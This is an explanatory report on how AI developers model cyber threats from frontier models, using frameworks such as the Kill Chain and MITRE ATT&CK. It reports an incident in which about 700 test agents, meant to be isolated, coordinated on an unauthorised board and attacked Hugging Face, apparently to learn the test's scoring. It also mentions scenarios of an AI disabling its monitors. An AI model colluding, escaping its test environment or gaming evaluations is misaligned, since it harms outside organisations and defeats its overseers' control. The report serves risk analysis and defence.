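# Cyber threat modelling for frontier AI models: attack vectors, exploit chains, precursors and weaponization

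## What a cyber threat model is, and the terms it uses

Cyber threat modelling for frontier AI means working out in advance how someone could use a frontier model to carry out a cyberattack, and at which points the model's help would change the outcome. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, currently mostly large language models that can write and run code. The companies that build these models, government institutes and independent researchers all do threat modelling. The results help them decide what to test a model for and which requests it should refuse.

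A *threat model* is a structured account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and with what help from an AI model. The "who" is a *threat actor*, which can be anyone from a novice working alone to a state-backed team. Threat modelling is older than language models, and the glossary entry *threat modeling* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of a particular thing, such as an application, a host or a piece of data. AI developers use the term more broadly. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other large developers, describes threat modelling as anticipating how various actors might use frontier AI to do harm and mapping the routes by which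 they could do it. A bank's security team models threats to the bank itself, but an AI developer has to model threats that pass through its product to victims and networks it doesn't know in advance, so it reasons about typical attackers and typical targets.

### Threat intelligence and capability evaluations

Threat intelligence is one of two kinds of work that contribute to a threat model and that people sometimes mistake for one. It is knowledge about attackers, including their past actions, malicious software, tools and habits. For example, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts by type 13,873 actions observed across 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The data cover only what those users did with the models available at the time, not what attackers whom Anthropic failed to catch did or what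 the same users would do with a stronger model.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do under test conditions. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) lists the usual forms: capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model attacks small prepared targets; cyber ranges, in which it works through a simulated network; question-and-answer tests of knowledge; forecasting studies; and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. The paper argues that the resulting scores are hard to act on. A high score in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) does not show a defender what to buy or change.

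A threat model is a conditional claim that if an AI model can do a particular task, a particular kind of attacker can complete a step that used to stop them. Evaluations provide evidence about the first half of the claim, and threat intelligence about the second. *Uplift* is the improvement in an attacker's results compared with the tools available without the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reserves special treatment for risks that a model increases, and leaves aside cases where the model does about as well as a search engine.

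### An intrusion at a fictional company

An invented example illustrates most of the remaining terms. Staff at Harrow Freight, a haulage firm, log in from home through a remote-access server. The server's software has a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets an outsider make the system do something its owner never allowed. A criminal obtains an *exploit*, the code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. The software's maker released a fix five weeks ago, but Harrow has not installed it, so the flaw is an *n-day*, where "n" is the number of days since disclosure. If the criminal had used the exploit before a fix existed, the flaw would have been a *zero-day*, and even a company that installs new fixes every day would have been exposed.

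The exploit runs the criminal's program, the *payload*, on the server. Here the payload is a small tool for remote control. The criminal now has *initial access*, a first foothold inside the company. The exposed server was the *attack vector*, or route in, and a deceptive email to a clerk would have been another. The payload then connects to a machine that the criminal runs and waits for commands over that connection, which is called the *command and control* (C2) channel.

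The remote-access server holds nothing worth stealing, so the criminal looks around, finds an administrator's password, logs in to the accounts system and from there reaches the backups. Moving from machine to machine within a network like this is called *lateral movement*. Finally, the criminal copies the customer records, encrypts the originals and sends a ransom demand.

The *attack chain* is the whole sequence, from picking Harrow to demanding the money. An *exploit chain* is narrower and consists only of flaws exploited in sequence. This attack would have included one if the criminal had needed one flaw to enter the server and another to gain full rights over it. A *bottleneck* is a stage whose cost or difficulty stops most attackers, and it differs from one attacker to another. A novice might never obtain a working exploit, while an experienced gang might have many and be slowed instead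 by the painstaking work inside the network.

Only one step of the attack at Harrow needed a software flaw, because the criminal used a valid password to move between machines. Yet most testing of AI models has focused on finding and exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues objected in 2025 that evaluators had neglected other phases of an attack in which models showed promise, including reconnaissance and hiding from defenders.

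### The Cyber Kill Chain

The best-known way to divide an attack into stages is the seven-stage "kill chain" from the US defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) described it in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, drawing on intrusions that the company's response team observed between 2004 and 2010. They took the term from American military doctrine, where the chain runs from finding a target to assessing the strike, and a failure at any link halts the process. In their version, the intruder has to complete the chain and the defender tries to break it.

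1. *Reconnaissance*: the attacker researches and selects targets. At Harrow, the criminal searches for firms that run the flawed software.
2. *Weaponization*: the attacker joins an exploit to a remote-control program and makes a deliverable package. (Hutchins and colleagues call the whole package the payload; many other writers keep that word for the part that runs after the exploit has worked.)
3. *Delivery*: the package reaches the target. Lockheed Martin's team most often saw email attachments, websites and USB drives. Harrow's server was open to the internet, so the criminal could send the package straight to it.
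4. *Exploitation*: the attacker's code runs, usually through a software flaw, sometimes because a user falls for a trick.
5. *Installation*: the attacker leaves behind a program that keeps the way in open.
6. *Command and control*: the program calls out to the attacker's server, and the attacker can now work inside the network by hand.
7. *Actions on objectives*: the attacker does what they came for, whether that is theft, sabotage or a hop to another machine.

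The scheme helps defenders find places where an operation could fail. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a zero-day they had no protection against. In March the group reused the exploit but changed the packaging and delivery route. This evaded the earlier detections, but a defence at another stage held. By June the defenders had layered protections from weaponization through to command and control. On this view, an attacker with a zero-day can still be stopped if they reuse other parts of an earlier operation.

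The paper concludes from this that attackers have no inherent advantage. This conclusion assumes that intruders must reuse tools and infrastructure because replacing them every time would cost too much. Cheap AI labour could weaken that assumption, and Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of frontier AI is the falling cost of attack stages that used to be slow and expensive.

The model is also dated. It requires an adversary to pass through every stage, but an intruder who logs in with a stolen password has weaponized nothing and may install nothing. The last stage is very broad and includes everything the criminal did at Harrow after the control channel opened.

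### MITRE ATT&CK

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, produced something more detailed. In 2010 it set up a monitored part of its own corporate network as a laboratory, where one team imitated known attackers while another tried to detect them. The teams needed a shared list of what real intruders do. *MITRE ATT&CK®* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) reports that the list began in 2013, covering only Windows machines, and that MITRE released it to the public in 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics.

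A *tactic* is the attacker's immediate goal. A *technique* is a way of pursuing that goal, and a *procedure* is the specific way a particular group has carried out a technique. For example, if an intruder wants passwords, the tactic is credential access. Extracting the passwords from an operating system is a technique, and one group's use of a specific tool to do this is a procedure.

The catalogue has grown. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, and MITRE keeps separate matrices for mobile devices and industrial control systems. Texts from before April 2026 list 14 tactics because MITRE split "Defense Evasion" into Stealth and Defense Impairment that month, according to its *Updates* (2026) for April. MITRE describes each tactic in a line. The Kill Chain matches in the right-hand column are approximate and are not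 MITRE's.

| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do | Nearest Kill Chain stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning | Reconnaissance |
| Resource Development | Acquire tools, accounts or infrastructure | Weaponization, in part |
| Initial Access | Get into the network | Delivery and exploitation |
| Execution | Run malicious code | Exploitation |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold | Installation |
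| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions | Actions on objectives |
| Stealth | Pass for normal behaviour | None in particular |
| Defense Impairment | Break the defenders' tools | None in particular |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | Actions on objectives |
| Discovery | Learn how the network is laid out | Actions on objectives |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the network | Actions on objectives |
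| Collection | Gather the data of interest | Actions on objectives |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised machines | Command and control |
| Exfiltration | Get the data out | Actions on objectives |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy | Actions on objectives |

Seven of ATT&CK's fifteen tactics fall within the Kill Chain's last stage, so ATT&CK gives much more detail about what attackers do inside a network. However, it doesn't present an attack as a sequence. Tactics are labels, a technique can have several of them, and an attacker need not follow them in order. The Kill Chain is therefore a better starting point for finding where a novice would get stuck, but writing a detection rule or comparing two incident reports requires ATT&CK's techniques.

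Strom and colleagues warn against treating MITRE's catalogue as a checklist. It includes ordinary commands that attackers use to look up network settings, but administrators use them too, and an alert on every use would overwhelm analysts. MITRE builds the catalogue largely from publicly reported incidents, so new behaviour is added late, and most incidents never become public. Guru and colleagues found forms of autonomous attack with no entry in the version they used, and MITRE's October 2026 release added techniques that involve AI.

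MITRE runs a related catalogue, ATLAS, which *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes as a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. The threat models in this report instead cover attacks in which the attacker uses AI as a tool.

STRIDE is Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat to software: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Designers ask which of the six could happen in each part of a system, so STRIDE is more useful for finding what might go wrong in a product than for working out how an attacker would proceed.

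### How AI developers took over these tools

In late 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. These were the first *frontier AI frameworks*, documents in which a developer sets out how it will handle the most extreme risks from its models. More than a dozen companies followed. Most of these risks had not yet occurred, so the companies had few accident statistics to use and borrowed threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum recommends two approaches to threat modelling. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask what AI would have to contribute, or they can start from something a model can do and ask who might misuse it.

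By February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum was listing the Kill Chain, ATT&CK and STRIDE as frameworks that AI-cyber threat models often use, and telling companies to spell out the sequence of steps an attacker must take. This is the industry's account of its own good practice. The Forum says that "several" firms have built such modelling into their risk management, but does not show how well any of them do it.

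AI developers also use the tools for a different purpose. Lockheed Martin's defenders owned the network and could put a sensor or a block at every stage of an attack. An AI developer sees requests and answers. It cannot patch Harrow's server, but it can withhold help or close an account. A stage therefore matters to the developer to the extent that the model's help would get an attacker through it.

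### Dual use

Withholding help can hinder defenders as well as attackers, because most cyber skills are *dual-use*, meaning both groups need them. A model that can find the flaw in Harrow's server can help the criminal break in or help the software's maker write the fix. This problem is older than AI. In ATT&CK, Strom and colleagues classify software as "malware" if it was made for malicious purposes and as a "tool" if a defender or a hired tester might equally use it. The "tool" category includes utilities that come with Windows.

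It is often impossible to tell from a request whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. The difference is whether the person has permission to access the system, which a developer can rarely check from a conversation. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic blocks some activities outright, such as ransomware development, and routes riskier dual-use work through a programme that verifies defenders. The Frontier Model Forum tells developers to weigh the benefit to defenders as well as the harm, because a threat model based only on harm would favour refusing everything.

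### Google DeepMind's three kinds of risk

Rodriguez and colleagues sort the ways in which AI could make cyberattacks worse under three headings.

*Capability uplift* means more people can carry out sophisticated attacks. Someone who could never have produced a working exploit for Harrow's server can now get one with a model's help.

*Throughput uplift* means that attackers can carry out more attacks in less time. The gang that already knew how to rob Harrow can now rob forty haulage firms in the time it used to spend on one. Each attack is no more sophisticated than before, so a test that only checks whether a model can do something new would miss the change.

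Their last heading is *novel risks from autonomous systems*, where software agents do the reconnaissance, deceive staff or run the intrusion themselves. When Hutchins and colleagues described command and control, they had in mind a person at the keyboard once the channel opened. An agent doing this work needs no sleep or wages, and its owner can run many copies.

The headings overlap. An agent that runs a whole intrusion also gives a novice an ability they lacked and lets a gang carry out more attacks. The headings are still worth separating because the evidence for each is different: what beginners achieve with and without a model, how many attacks a skilled group completes in a week, and how far an agent gets without human direction. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the models of the time mainly added speed and scale. They had tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash,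 so their judgement applies to models from that year.

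## Choosing the harms, the attackers and the assumptions

A threat model covers only a few of the attacks that an AI model could assist, so threat modellers have to choose which harms are bad enough to plan for, which attackers to take seriously, and what to assume about those attackers' skills and targets. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report divides this work into seven components, which are advisory. The PDF says companies "should" set out the steps of an attack, while the web version says they "often" do.

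### The Forum's components, applied to a hospital group

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would make ransomware attacks on hospitals worse. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment. The victim in this example is Northmere, an invented group that runs six hospitals on one shared network. The attackers are three people who have sold fake concert tickets online but never broken into a company.

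The Forum says that threat modelling typically begins with the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. To identify them, companies can study past catastrophes, survey experts or hold workshops with AI researchers and security specialists. For Northmere, the developer chooses a scenario in which all six hospitals lose their patient records and laboratory systems for ten days, ambulances go elsewhere, and some patients die as a result.

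The developer then states its assumptions. The Forum asks what tools, skills and resources an attack requires, how capable the attackers are, which vulnerabilities are in scope and what the attackers intend. In this example, the developer assumes that the crew wants money and has a few thousand dollars, ordinary laptops, a paid subscription to the model and no zero-days. Writing these assumptions down lets critics identify any that are wrong. For example, if the crew can rent finished ransomware from a criminal supplier, a model that can write ransomware adds little to what the crew can already do.

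After settling the assumptions, the developer writes the detailed scenario. The Forum wants it to specify the threat actor, vulnerabilities, techniques, stages and estimated impact. The stages of the Northmere scenario might look like this.

| Part | Entry for Northmere | What the entry assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Three fraudsters with no experience of intrusion | They can follow technical instructions and notice when a step fails |
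| Target | Six hospitals on one network | Security is typical for hospitals, and some updates are late |
| Prerequisites | A way in, ransomware, a means of taking payment | The crew can buy or rent whatever the model doesn't supply |
| Stages | Find an exposed system, enter, gain higher permissions, reach records and backups, encrypt, extort | Nobody at Northmere notices in time |
| Impact | Ten days without records at all six hospitals | The backups fail, and paper procedures cover only urgent cases |

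The developer can also use the scenario as a test case. Its staff send the requests the crew would send and see which ones get past the model's refusals and the automated safety systems.

The developer also projects where the crew would need the model's help or gain a large advantage from it, paying particular attention to bottlenecks. The Forum suggests tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated incident. It also recommends checking the scenario against real data, such as Mandiant's M-Trends report, which draws on the security firm's own incident response work. If such data showed that intruders mostly reach hospitals by a route the workshop had ignored, the developer would have to rewrite the "stages" row.

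Next, the developer connects the scenario to capability evaluations. The Forum's example of a benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair bugs in open-source software. This differs greatly from the Northmere scenario, because a model could fix every bug and still be unable to navigate a hospital network.

Evaluations designed for cyberattacks also have built-in assumptions. Many give the model a target that is certain to have a flaw. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls this a "presumption of guilt". Its tests used PACEbench, a suite in which some networks include machines with nothing to exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.59 on 17 tasks with a single vulnerable machine, but 0.37 on seven tasks with several machines. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.47 to 0.16.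 Liu and colleagues found that many agents struggled to tell vulnerable services from sound ones and got stuck investigating harmless machines. The task sets are small and the models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But Northmere's attackers would also have to work out which of several hundred machines was worth attacking.

The same report is a poor guide to whether a firewall would stop them, because its text and results table disagree. According to the text, no model got past the firewalls in the three defended tasks. But the table lists three models with a success rate of one in three, and those models' overall scores are consistent only with the table.

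The last component is regular updating. The Forum lists threat intelligence, capability assessments, security research and incident reports as reasons to revise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes more specific triggers for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers would re-test after any material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use or form of release. Under that rule, they would have to re-test the Northmere scenario after giving the model a new tool, even if the crew and the hospitals had not changed.

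### Two starting points: Meta and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes. Meta then looks for "threat scenarios", the causal routes that could lead to each outcome, identifies the model capabilities that would enable each scenario, and designs tests for them. Meta argues that outcomes are a more durable foundation than capabilities, which change with every new model.

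An outcome must meet four criteria. It must be plausible, meaning that Meta can identify a causal route to it and simulate that route. It must be catastrophic. It must be "net new", meaning that it could not be achieved at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of attacker using existing tools without general-purpose AI. Its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

In the Northmere scenario, whether the harm counts as "net new" depends on who the attackers are. Experienced gangs attacked hospitals with ransomware long before language models could help, so a scenario with such a gang would count only if AI made the attack much cheaper or larger. Three ticket fraudsters could not have done it without AI, so the same damage is net new when they cause it. This criterion is a sensible way to isolate what AI adds, but it also lets a developer exclude a very harmful attack because somebody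 could already carry it out.

Meta has also changed its assumptions about the target. The Forum's report reproduces an older wording in which the victim was a company that followed security best practice and had every update installed. Version 2 assumes security practices typical of the target's class of environment, so the scenario now covers a hospital that is late installing updates. Outsiders cannot check much beyond this, because Meta withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency and security.

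Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the predecessor of the report by Liu and colleagues, builds scenarios from three dimensions. The *deployment environment* is the setting in which the model operates and the resources it has there. The *threat source* is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. The *enabling capability* is what the model must be able to do. For cyber offence, the laboratory describes three environments:

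- anonymous criminal infrastructure, with hosting that ignores complaints and data bought from brokers;
- a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, with more than 50 nodes spread across different places;
- a clandestine state operation with a private store of zero-days.

In this scheme, the same model can pose different risks depending on how attackers access it. If Northmere's attackers use a model through a company's website, the company can watch for abuse and close their account, but nobody can do either if they download an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

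They also add *societal resilience*, a society's ability to withstand the harm and recover from it. At Northmere, working backups and rehearsed paper procedures would reduce the impact of the attack without any change to the model. They say a model crosses the threshold when environment, threat source and capability together exceed what society can absorb. They call for a holistic judgement rather than giving a formula, so two analysts who agreed on every fact about Northmere could still disagree about whether to release the model.

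Meta's method can miss a harm that nobody listed as an outcome. Shanghai AI Laboratory's method can generate many combinations of setting, attacker and skill without establishing how bad each would be. The two overlap in practice, since Shanghai AI Laboratory also defines "red lines", outcomes it considers intolerable, and "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings.

### Why the tier of attacker matters

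Northmere's crew might need the model to explain every step, but a working ransomware gang or a state intelligence service would gain mostly speed and scale. If the developer tested only whether the model helps beginners, it would learn almost nothing about how much the model would help the gang or the intelligence service.

Nearly all published frontier safety policies set triggers for offensive cyber capabilities, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But the Frontier Model Forum observes that its members' frameworks focus mostly on the risk that models lower the barriers for low-skilled attackers. They generally set no thresholds for *advanced persistent threats* (APTs), the highly skilled and well-resourced groups that may be able to do the most damage. Microsoft is a partial exception, since its highest level includes help to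 "a well-resourced and expert actor", according to the Forum's table.

The Forum offers two possible reasons for the gap. APTs may get less immediate value from AI tools, and they may pay more attention to international norms. The first reason is reasonable if value means new skills, but weaker if it means the number of attacks a group can run at once. The second fits badly with the Forum's own recommendation to study NotPetya as a precedent. The American and British governments attributed that destructive malware, which spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017, to the Russian military.

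Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 analysis describes a different set of attackers: those who automate their work to reach more victims at lower cost, highly skilled attackers who breach hardened systems from end to end, and well-resourced organisations that run campaigns against several strategic targets at once. It does not explicitly describe any of the three as novices. In its capture-the-flag tests, the laboratory assumes a "semi-knowledgeable" person who uses the model against known vulnerabilities.

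For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues use four tiers. *Ordinary users* run a model as they find it and use any published tricks to get round its refusals. *Skilled developers* can modify a model on a single machine with public tools. *Professional teams* can retrain it fully and build agents around it. *Well-resourced actors* have data, money and computing power comparable to the original developer's. These tiers measure skill with AI models, not skill at intrusion, so a veteran ransomware gang could fall in the bottom tier with Northmere's ticket fraudsters.

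Tse and colleagues consider the interaction between tiers more important than any single tier. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A threat model that treats Northmere's crew in isolation would correctly rate them as unable to remove the safeguards themselves, but it would leave out the risk that they could download a modified model and use it against hospitals.

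The Forum leaves open how to compare a little help to many attackers with a lot of help to one. A model might make a thousand novices slightly more successful, or let a single group carry out an enormous attack. The total damage could be similar, but a developer would need different evidence to predict each outcome.

### Whether attackers would use the model

The Northmere scenario also assumes that the crew would choose to use the model. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that most cyber evaluations do not address this assumption. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard and estimates its frequency and consequences. A capability test identifies the hazard and supplies only part of the frequency estimate.

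Lukošiūtė and Swanda propose four factors that affect whether attackers adopt a tool: whether it cuts costs, whether it lets them reach many more victims, how easy it is to use, and whether it helps them evade defences. To assess impact, they ask who would adopt the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it enables attacks by people who could not carry them out before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre found no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and language models write fluent deceptive emails cheaply. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what had held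 phishers back, but they acknowledge that slow adoption is another possible explanation. Counts of attacks also would not show whether each email had become more convincing.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then tested their approach on AI chatbots used as assistants by attackers. They wrote 100 requests for help with small technical tasks, phrased neutrally, as an attacker might phrase them mid-operation. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90 to 99 per cent of the requests and answered 33 to 55 per cent correctly. They judged the risk to be only moderate, because the chatbots sped up known techniques but did not let complete novices carry out whole attacks.

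The experiment also shows that assumptions about how requests are worded can change the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 93 per cent of the neutral requests, but with 64 per cent when the request revealed the malicious purpose. It complied with 8 per cent of a set of blunt requests from another benchmark, HarmBench. A developer who assumes that criminals will state their purpose will greatly overestimate how well its refusals work.

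The objection's argument about method holds up. Nobody can infer from an accuracy of 55 per cent whether three ticket fraudsters would try to rob Northmere, or how long its hospitals would be without records. The verdict of "moderate" is weaker, partly because it concerns chatbots from 2024. Anthropic's data on banned accounts show that attackers do use these tools, but not how much damage followed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also said they would be more worried by a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training, or by openly available tools that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack. Part of the first condition has since come closer to being met. Tse and colleagues report that open-weight models are increasingly at the frontier of capability and that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training.

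The framework also doesn't specify how to weigh its seven factors against one another, so someone else could apply them and arrive at "high". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) partly addresses this. It applies a risk model to nine scenarios and separates the probability that an attack succeeds from the harm a successful attack does. It presents the resulting estimates as useful for setting priorities.

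Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that broad testing is valuable as an early warning because nobody can predict which capabilities attackers will adopt. They answer that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. That may be right for researchers choosing what to study, but a developer has to make decisions about a model before releasing it, when attackers have not yet had the chance to adopt it. At that point, capability tests are among the few kinds of direct evidence available.

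### An attack without a malicious user

All of the scenarios so far involve a person who wants to do harm, but an attack in July 2026 did not. Between July 11 and 13, intruders attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own AI agents, which had been taking part in a test of their cyber skills, had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026).

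METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked. No one had asked the agents to carry it out or stood to profit from it.

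This case doesn't fit the Northmere table well. There is no criminal for the "actor" row, and the adoption factors of Lukošiūtė and Swanda don't apply, since no attacker weighed costs and picked a tool. The safeguards also differ. A developer can refuse a criminal's request or close the criminal's account, but here the agents were already running on OpenAI's side. The outcome would have depended on whether they could reach the outside world or each other, and on how quickly someone noticed.

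Published methods only partly cover such a case. In its 2025 cyber analysis, Shanghai AI Lab defines the threat source as misuse by malicious actors, which rules the incident out. Tse and colleagues also count misaligned models and human error as threat sources, but they leave loss-of-control risks out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes these risks worse than they are with closed models.

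Meta comes closer, with a separate category for loss of control. Its scenarios include an AI system that disables its monitors, or one that behaves in use in ways that tests did not predict. Meta says that these risks can arise during internal deployment, before any customer has access. The outcomes in that category, however, are failures of the developer's own oversight. The Hugging Face attack involved such a failure, but it also damaged another organisation's network. Meta covers that kind of damage under cybersecurity, where it considers adversarial use the more likely cause.

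The Frontier Model Forum notes that certain frameworks distinguish deliberate misuse from unintentional hazards, but its instructions for projecting harm cover only deliberate misuse. Its suggested precedents nevertheless include the Morris Worm, which disrupted much of the early internet in 1988 after spreading far more aggressively than the graduate student who released it had intended. To cover the modern equivalent, a developer would have to write a scenario in which the actor is its own agent under test, the prerequisites include any connection out of the test environment, and the victim is a company that never agreed to take part.

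## Attack vectors and how AI changes them

The Northmere crew first needed a way in, and incident records suggest that attackers rely on a few routes. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority for cyber security, published its annual review in November 2026, covering the year to the end of August. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the review found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and exploitation of remote services. ITPro doesn't break the percentage down by route or give the number of incidents behind it, so it's unclear from the article whether phishing, for example, matters more than stolen passwords.

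Two other sources give narrower figures. The security company Darktrace (2026) published regional shares from its own findings, and Computer Weekly's *Almost half of UK businesses hit by cyber attacks* reports on the British government's annual survey.

| Source | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, according to ITPro | Incidents at large organisations that began through any of the four routes | 88% |
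| Darktrace | Incidents in the Americas that began with stolen or misused accounts | Nearly 70% |
| Darktrace | Incidents in Europe that began with compromised cloud accounts and email | 58% |
| UK government survey, according to Computer Weekly | Businesses that experienced phishing in 2025–26 | 38% |

These percentages measure different things. The survey counts businesses, and can include those where a phishing email fooled nobody. Darktrace's European figure combines cloud accounts with email, which the NCSC's list would treat as two routes. The routes also overlap, because attackers often use phishing emails to get passwords. If an attacker then logs in with a stolen password, one analyst might record the break-in as phishing and another as misuse of a valid account.

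### Exposed applications

An exposed application is a program that answers requests from the open internet, such as a customer portal. To break in through one, an attacker has to find an organisation running a flawed version and have an exploit that works against it, but doesn't have to fool an employee.

AI can reduce the effort needed both to find exposed systems and to exploit them. Tom Lovell, of the IT company Infinity Group, told ITPro that attackers can automate more of the process, including identifying exposed systems. Google has found that attackers have also begun to automate turning newly published fixes into working exploits, the Hindustan Times reports.

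The wider figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) in November. NTN24's article on the report, *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, says that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, then jumped to 22 in August. Defenders who search their own code with AI would also increase disclosures, and the August jump may not last.

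Patching still works against n-days. Sam Thornton, of the security company Bridewell, told ITPro that organisations should prioritise patches by how exposed the service is, how important it is, and whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw. For old equipment that can't be patched safely, he recommends separating it from other systems, restricting access with a firewall and watching for unusual activity.

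But organisations now have less time to do this. According to DIGIT, the NCSC judged in 2025 that the gap between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and expected AI to shorten it further. Harrow Freight, by comparison, left its server open for five weeks. *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), a summary of the NCSC's review written by the British technology trade association techUK, adds that manual patching cannot keep up with the speed at which machines discover flaws. As a longer-term remedy, it describes software designed to prevent whole classes of flaw.

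### Phishing

A phisher needs a believable message and a way to profit from the response, such as a fake login page that collects passwords. Language models reduce the effort of research and writing, especially for an attacker working in a foreign language.

According to NTN24's account of a Google report, the Iranian group APT42 uses language models, including Google's Gemini, for reconnaissance and social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attack).

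An effect is harder to see in the totals. Computer Weekly reports that phishing affected 42 per cent of British businesses in 2023–24 and 38 per cent two years later, while impersonation fell from 17 to 12 per cent. Yet people interviewed for the same survey tended to say that phishing had become easier to commit and more sophisticated. Both the figures and the interviewees could be right, because the survey counts a business once whether it receives one deceptive email or a thousand. The puzzle that Lukošiūtė and Swanda found in the 2023 figures therefore persists in the later ones, and the survey doesn't settle whether AI has made phishing more successful.

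The most useful defence against phishing is the *passkey*, which does not depend on the victim spotting bad writing. It replaces the password with a cryptographic key that works only on the genuine site, so a victim who believes the email has no password to type into the fake page. The NCSC promotes passkeys as safer than passwords, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

Passkeys don't protect everything a victim can hand over. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a group that ran a fake portal for joining a community of language-model users. The group tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained an active access token, which proves that someone has already logged in. With that token, the attackers could bypass both the password and the second login check.

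### Valid accounts

An attacker with someone else's working password, access key or token doesn't need an exploit. Darktrace says the 2025 breaches at Jaguar Land Rover, Marks & Spencer and Salesforce all began with a compromised identity. Darktrace has a commercial interest in this view, because it sells AI security software and its release recommends watching for accounts that behave abnormally, but techUK's summary of the NCSC review also lists weak credentials among the usual causes of successful attacks.

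Much of this route needs no AI. Attackers can find keys that programmers have accidentally published, or use malware that copies saved passwords. A language model could help search a large stolen archive for credentials. NTN24 reports that groups linked to China use models to analyse stolen data, but it doesn't say that they were looking for passwords.

AI contributes most clearly to an unusual version of the route, in which North Korean operatives apply for remote IT jobs under false identities. According to NTN24, they use language models to fabricate CVs and prepare for interviews. If the application succeeds, the employer gives the operative an account. A login check can't detect this because the person logging in is the person the company hired, so the employer has to catch the deception during recruitment.

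Strong authentication can make a stolen password less useful, and *least privilege*, which gives each account access only to what its owner needs, can limit the damage. Lovell recommends both, along with regular reviews of administrators' accounts and of "machine identities", the accounts that programs use to connect to one another. Machine identities are easy to overlook because no employee logs in with them.

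The Northmere crew could use this route by buying a nurse's password. A model's ability to write exploits would then matter less than its ability to help the crew get from the nurse's account to the backups.

### Remote services

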